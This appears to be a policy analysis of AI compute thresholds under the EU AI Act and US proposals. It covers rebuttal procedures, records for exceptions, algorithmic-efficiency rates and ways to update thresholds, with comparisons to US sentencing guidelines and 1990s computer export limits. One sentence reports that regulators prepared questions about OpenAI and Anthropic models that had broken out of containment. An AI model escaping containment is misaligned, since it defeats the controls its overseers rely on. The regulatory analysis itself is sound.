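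Under the Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding, the provider has the burden of proof, and safeguards are not grounds for an exception. A dangerous model with good safeguards stays in the class, although the provider can point to the safeguards to show how it is managing the risk. This makes sense, because an exempt provider would no longer be required to keep the safeguards in place.

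Submitting arguments doesn't suspend the provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the provider is told of the decision. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. A provider whose model meets the threshold on 1 June and who gets a decision on 1 September therefore has to comply for those three months either way. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, so a long wait could leave a provider with little benefit even from a successful argument. But if arguments did suspend the duties, every provider would have a reason to submit them.

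An exception isn't permanent. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, for instance if further training greatly improves the model's scores.

For a model below the threshold, the Commission has the burden of making the case for designation, using the factors in Annex XIII. The duties start when the provider learns of the decision. After six months the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only with "objective, detailed and new reasons". A provider who thinks the Commission misread the original evidence would have to go to court.

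Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act builds uncertainty about systemic risk into the law, as a flexible and uncertain legal category, rather than resolving it. Published decisions could reduce that uncertainty one case at a time, as court judgments do, but none are available yet.

### Whether any provider has tried

No attempt at a rebuttal had become public by early December 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describes a confidential platform through which providers file their notices, so an attempt may have happened without becoming public. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the systemic-risk class, but the list can't show whether anyone has attempted a rebuttal. A model may be missing because its provider won an exception, because the model never reached the threshold, or because nobody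 notified the Commission.

There is no public record of any designation either. The scientific panel that can alert the Commission to a risky model has existed only since June 2026, ten months after the duties began to apply. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that by late November the panel had helped write questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken out of containment. It mentions the AI Office's first enforcement actions but no designations.

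Many borderline cases may never produce a formal decision. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers when those are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Talking first is quick and probably gets more cooperation. But if a provider and an official agree privately that a model is harmless, later providers and anyone reviewing the threshold learn nothing from the case.

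### What judges write down when they leave the range

The Sentencing Commission explained in its first manual that it planned to monitor departures from its guidelines and study judges' stated reasons for them, so that it could refine the guidelines over time.

Under federal law, a judge who sentences outside the guideline range must give a specific reason in open court and on a written form. The court then has 30 days to send that form to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, along with the charges, any plea agreement and the probation officer's report. The public can't normally see the forms, but the Commission publishes totals from them. An AI regulator could likewise keep individual records confidential to protect trade secrets, and publish totals showing how often it made exceptions and why.

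The reasons matter because counts alone can mislead, as the similar figures for robbery and drug trafficking showed. The form has a box for judges who disagree with the guideline's policy, so the Commission can distinguish objections to a tier from cases where the defendant was unusual. Only the objections are an argument for changing the tier. Judges can also tick a box for the nature of the offence and the defendant's history, but it fits nearly every case, so the Commission learns very little from it.

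Until November 2025, judges first calculated the sentencing range, then considered the grounds for departure listed in the manual, and finally considered the broader aims in the sentencing statute, which could justify a variance. An amendment then removed the second step and deleted most of the listed departures. The main ones left are the reductions for helping an investigation and for pleading guilty under an early-plea programme. The Commission explained that judges had increasingly relied on variances instead, and that it did not intend the change to alter sentences.

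The shorter procedure saves work, and judges can still consider the same facts. But listed departures gave everyone a shared name for each reason. Under a general power, judges may describe the same problem differently, which makes patterns harder to find. An AI regulator with few cases should probably reverse the Sentencing Commission's order, starting with a general power to make exceptions and adding named grounds as the same reasons recur.

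### What a record of an exception should contain

A later reviewer should be able to check the decision without asking the people who made it. That takes at least the following:

1. The exact version of the model, its training compute, the method of counting and any earlier or teacher model it depends on.
2. The threshold in force that day and the harm it was meant to prevent.
3. The kind of exception. The model may lack the dangerous ability, the proxy may have mismeasured it, or the threshold may be wrong for every similar model.
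4. All the tests, including failed and abandoned runs, with the names of the testers and of whoever paid them.
5. The best evidence against the exception and the official's answer to it.
6. The person who decided, and any interest that person had in the result.
7. The conditions, an end date and the changes that would reopen the case.
8. What happened to the model over the next year or two.

The last item is the easiest to neglect because nobody is waiting for it, but without it a regulator can't tell whether its exceptions were right. Refusals need the same record, because a regulator can't check whether officials treated similar models alike by looking only at the requests they granted.

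### How fast a compute line ages

Exceptions can correct a threshold only while they are few, and a fixed compute line misses more models each year as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of k each year, the time for a tenfold drop is

months = 12 × ln 10 / ln k.

| Fall in compute needed, per year | Time for a tenfold drop | Compute needed after three years for an ability that first took 10^25 FLOP |
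|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 25 months | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Sixfold | 15 months | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| Sixtyfold | 7 months | 4.6 × 10^19 |

At the slowest of these rates, an ability that requires 10^26 FLOP today (the American threshold) will require only 10^25 FLOP (the European threshold) in about two years.

The threefold figure goes back to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), which estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. A tenfold drop takes 3.3 halvings, so on this estimate alone it could take anywhere from 17 months to nearly four years.

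Newer estimates differ by much more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper by Ho and other researchers at Epoch AI, put many tests on a single scale and estimated roughly sixfold a year. In December 2025 Aaron Scher argued in a LessWrong post that the rate might be about sixtyfold for "catch-up" progress, meaning the fall in compute needed to match an ability that some model has already reached.

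A sixtyfold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability is unlikely to have lasted long. After three years at that rate, an ability that first took 10^25 FLOP would take less compute than training GPT-2 did in 2019. The figure more plausibly describes a short burst, or how quickly followers can copy a leader, partly by training on the leader's outputs. A regulator should still care about it, because a follower's model can do the same harm.

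*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, complicates all of these figures because it found that much of the past gain came from changes that help large training runs far more than small ones. Drafters may therefore have no single rate to use, and a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, such as the old American one for biological models, could go out of date more slowly than one of 10^26.

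Updating a compute threshold can mean lowering it or raising it, depending on its purpose. Suppose the threshold is 10^26, the compute needed for a fixed ability falls threefold a year, and the largest training runs grow 4.5-fold a year. After two years, a threshold meant to catch the same dangerous ability should be 1.1 × 10^25. One meant to catch only the largest runs should be 2 × 10^27, about 180 times higher. Legislators who call a threshold outdated should say which purpose they have in mind, because otherwise some will raise the number and others will lower it.

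### Ways to move the line

| Method | What happens if nobody acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | The old line stays | A reviewer may only be able to recommend |
| Indexing | The line moves by formula | The formula may follow the wrong trend |
| Delegated power to amend | The old line stays | Officials can put off a disputed decision |
| Expiry date | The duty ends, unless the law names a fallback | Delay rewards whoever prefers the fallback |

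California relies on an annual review, in which its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Only the legislature can change the threshold, and it may ignore the recommendations. The first are due by 1 January 2027, so nobody can yet judge how well the review works.

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, a yearly review is about right, because the threshold will be off by a factor of three by the time of each review. Keeping the error that small would take a review every seven months if the compute needed fell sixfold a year, and every three months if it fell sixtyfold. No legislature works that fast, which is the main reason to give an agency the power to amend the threshold.

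The EU requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) called 10^25 an initial figure and added that the class of risky models might change as society adapts to more advanced ones. For instance, if hospitals and banks become much harder to hack, a model that is dangerous today may not need the same duties later.

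The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the official text as amended to 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25. The Commission's Joint Research Centre had outside experts working on the question from September 2024, so a lack of study does not obviously explain why the threshold is unchanged. Their reports, listed in JRC (2025), include one on training compute thresholds and another on sorting general-purpose models into categories. But LexisNexis reported in February 2026 that the Commission had given lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, even as it made the compute threshold a priority.

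The wording "when necessary" leaves the Commission to decide when the duty begins. By contrast, it must review the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment, every year, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions. Bertuzzi presents the delay as a conflict between adapting the law and keeping it predictable. Predictability helps a company that is planning a training run a year ahead. The Commission could protect it by announcing a new threshold six or twelve months before the change applies, rather than leaving everyone to guess whether one is coming.

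Even under a delegated power, an amendment can be delayed by six months, because the European Parliament and the EU governments have three months to object and can take three more. If compute grows threefold a year, that wait would leave the new threshold out of date by a factor of 1.7 on its first day. A change would also affect companies that modify another company's systemic-risk model. Under the guidelines, they usually take on a provider's duties when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original figure is unknown, the limit is a third of the main threshold, so raising the main threshold would relax that rule too.

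Indexing avoids the wait for a revision because the law contains the formula from the start. The Sentencing Commission used consumer prices to update its table of financial losses, and an official agency publishes those prices every month. No comparable official index exists for training efficiency. A legislature that assumed the compute needed for training falls threefold each year would be off by a factor of four after two years if the true rate was sixfold, and by a factor of 400 if it was sixtyfold.

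Like any relative threshold, one indexed to the largest training run can exempt older models from duties while they are still dangerous. Companies also usually keep the size of that run secret. Indexing is therefore safest for light duties such as notification, where an error does little harm.

An expiry date is meant to force a decision, but legislators may fail to make one. The American statute behind export controls expired in 1994, and President Clinton kept the controls running by declaring a national emergency. A better expiry clause would name the threshold that applies if nobody agrees on a new one. Developers have a reason to help finish the review on time if that fallback is stricter than the current threshold, but a reason to delay it if their duty simply lapses.

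These methods can be combined to keep an agency from avoiding a decision, though they can't ensure that it decides well. A law could give the agency the power to amend, require a decision with published reasons every six months even if the decision is to do nothing, and set a fallback in case the agency misses the date.

### Fifteen years to correct the crack ratio

The Sentencing Commission had the power to amend its guidelines and plenty of evidence when it tried to change the 100-to-1 ratio between powder and crack cocaine. In 1995 it voted 4–3 to treat equal weights of the two drugs equally. Congress blocked the amendment, the first time it had rejected one.

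The Commission asked Congress to narrow the gap in 1997 and again in 2002, without success. In 2007 it lowered the crack tiers by two levels without changing the ratio in the statute, and this time Congress let the change stand. The change had a limited effect on the people closest to the statutory thresholds. For a first offender with 5 grams of crack, the guideline range fell from 63–78 months to 51–63, but the mandatory minimum kept the sentence at 60 months or more.

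In 2010 Congress finally raised the five-year threshold for crack to 28 grams and the ten-year threshold to 280, which cut the ratio to about 18 to 1. The new ratio was closer to what the evidence supported, but it had no better empirical basis than the original because it was a compromise in the Senate, where the bill had started at 1 to 1.

Congress's veto is defensible because elected politicians should have the final word on punishment and the Commission had been split. But a veto is most likely to block changes to the most disputed thresholds, while technical changes pass because few people notice them. An EU amendment that moved many companies in or out of the systemic-risk class would face a similar risk of veto in the European Parliament.

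Before the statute changed, *Kimbrough* let judges correct the Commission's extrapolated tiers case by case, but not the thresholds Congress had set. A drafter who wants exceptions to work should check which parts of a scheme officials may set aside.

People already in prison needed a separate remedy. The Commission made its 2007 change retroactive, and courts shortened the sentences of more than 16,000 prisoners by about two years on average. Congress waited until 2018 to let people sentenced under the old statute seek reductions under the 2010 law. AI laws need similar rules for models already in use. If a threshold falls from 10^26 to 10^25, the law has to specify whether a model released last year at 5 × 10^25 now needs an assessment.

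### Export limits on computers

The United States also set thresholds in computing power in the 1990s, when exporters needed a licence to sell fast computers to countries such as China, India and Russia. The government measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Training compute is a total number of operations rather than a speed, but officials faced the same problem of a fixed threshold becoming outdated as technology improved.

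| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers, in MTOPS | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995, in force from January 1996 | 7,000 | |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 2.3 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

*The increase between July 1999 and August 2000 came in two steps. Military buyers had lower limits until August 2000.*

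The limit rose 27-fold in six years, staying the same for more than three years and then roughly tripling each year. While it was fixed, manufacturers kept applying for licences to sell increasingly ordinary machines. Once it began rising, a company that designed a product around one limit could find the limit far higher by the time the product shipped.

In December 2000, the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress, reported that a buyer could exceed the limit by linking many uncontrolled machines together, and that MTOPS had become an outdated measure of computing power. Raising the limit could not solve either problem. The government did not replace MTOPS until 2006.

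In 2002 the same agency examined the latest increase, from 85,000 to 190,000. The law required the President to justify such a change by assessing how easily foreigners could get the computers, what military uses they had, and how those uses would affect national security. The President's report focused on availability and did not fully address the other two factors.

It was fair to consider availability, because if buyers can get the same machine from another country, a licence requirement achieves little and exporters lose sales. But a computer that could help design a weapon in 1996 could still do so in 2002, however widely it was sold. Officials had gradually changed the threshold from one based on danger to one based on which computers were still worth controlling. They may have had good reasons, but without a written analysis nobody could tell whether they had relaxed it after careful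 thought or simply to keep up with the market.

AI regulators will face the same pressure. As more companies pass 10^25 FLOP, raising the threshold will seem like a routine way to keep the workload manageable. But if the threshold is there because of what models at that level can do, only evidence about the danger justifies raising it. Regulators can handle the extra paperwork by simplifying the duties or hiring more staff.

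### Recognising a threshold that has failed

Exceptions can become the norm. The EU procedure makes this more likely because a rebuttal compares a model with the most advanced ones, while the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP. By the end of 2028, the threshold may cover well over a hundred models, most of them far behind the most advanced, and many of their providers would have a legitimate case for an exception. The Commission would then in effect be changing the threshold through individual decisions.

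The share of requests that succeed is a poor measure of how well a threshold is set. If 50 models cross a line, ten providers ask for an exception and eight succeed, then 80 per cent of requests succeed but only 16 per cent of models are exempt. The providers with the best cases are also the most likely to ask. It is more useful to check whether the exceptions share a reason. If seven of the eight models are old designs that used compute inefficiently, the regulator can write that reason into the rule so that later providers don't have to argue for it. Eight unrelated reasons would suggest that the exceptions procedure is working as intended.

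A threshold that every model reaches no longer helps anyone decide which models to examine. An empty tier is harder to interpret. An upper tier for models that could cause disasters may be empty because no model is that dangerous yet, because developers stop just short of the threshold, or because the threshold is too high. Testing a few models below the threshold can show which explanation is right, and a regulator should do this before removing the tier or leaving it unchanged for another year.

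The reviewer should also be suspicious of revisions that always go the same way. If increases and decreases were equally likely, five changes in a row would all go the same way about 6 per cent of the time. But the direction alone proves little, because a steady trend can justify a steady correction, as inflation did for the table of losses. The reviewer should look for evidence that could have supported a move in the other direction, and for a record that somebody considered it.

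The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them. That would protect small firms from an agency that wants more power, but it would also stop the agency from lowering the thresholds if better training methods make smaller models dangerous.
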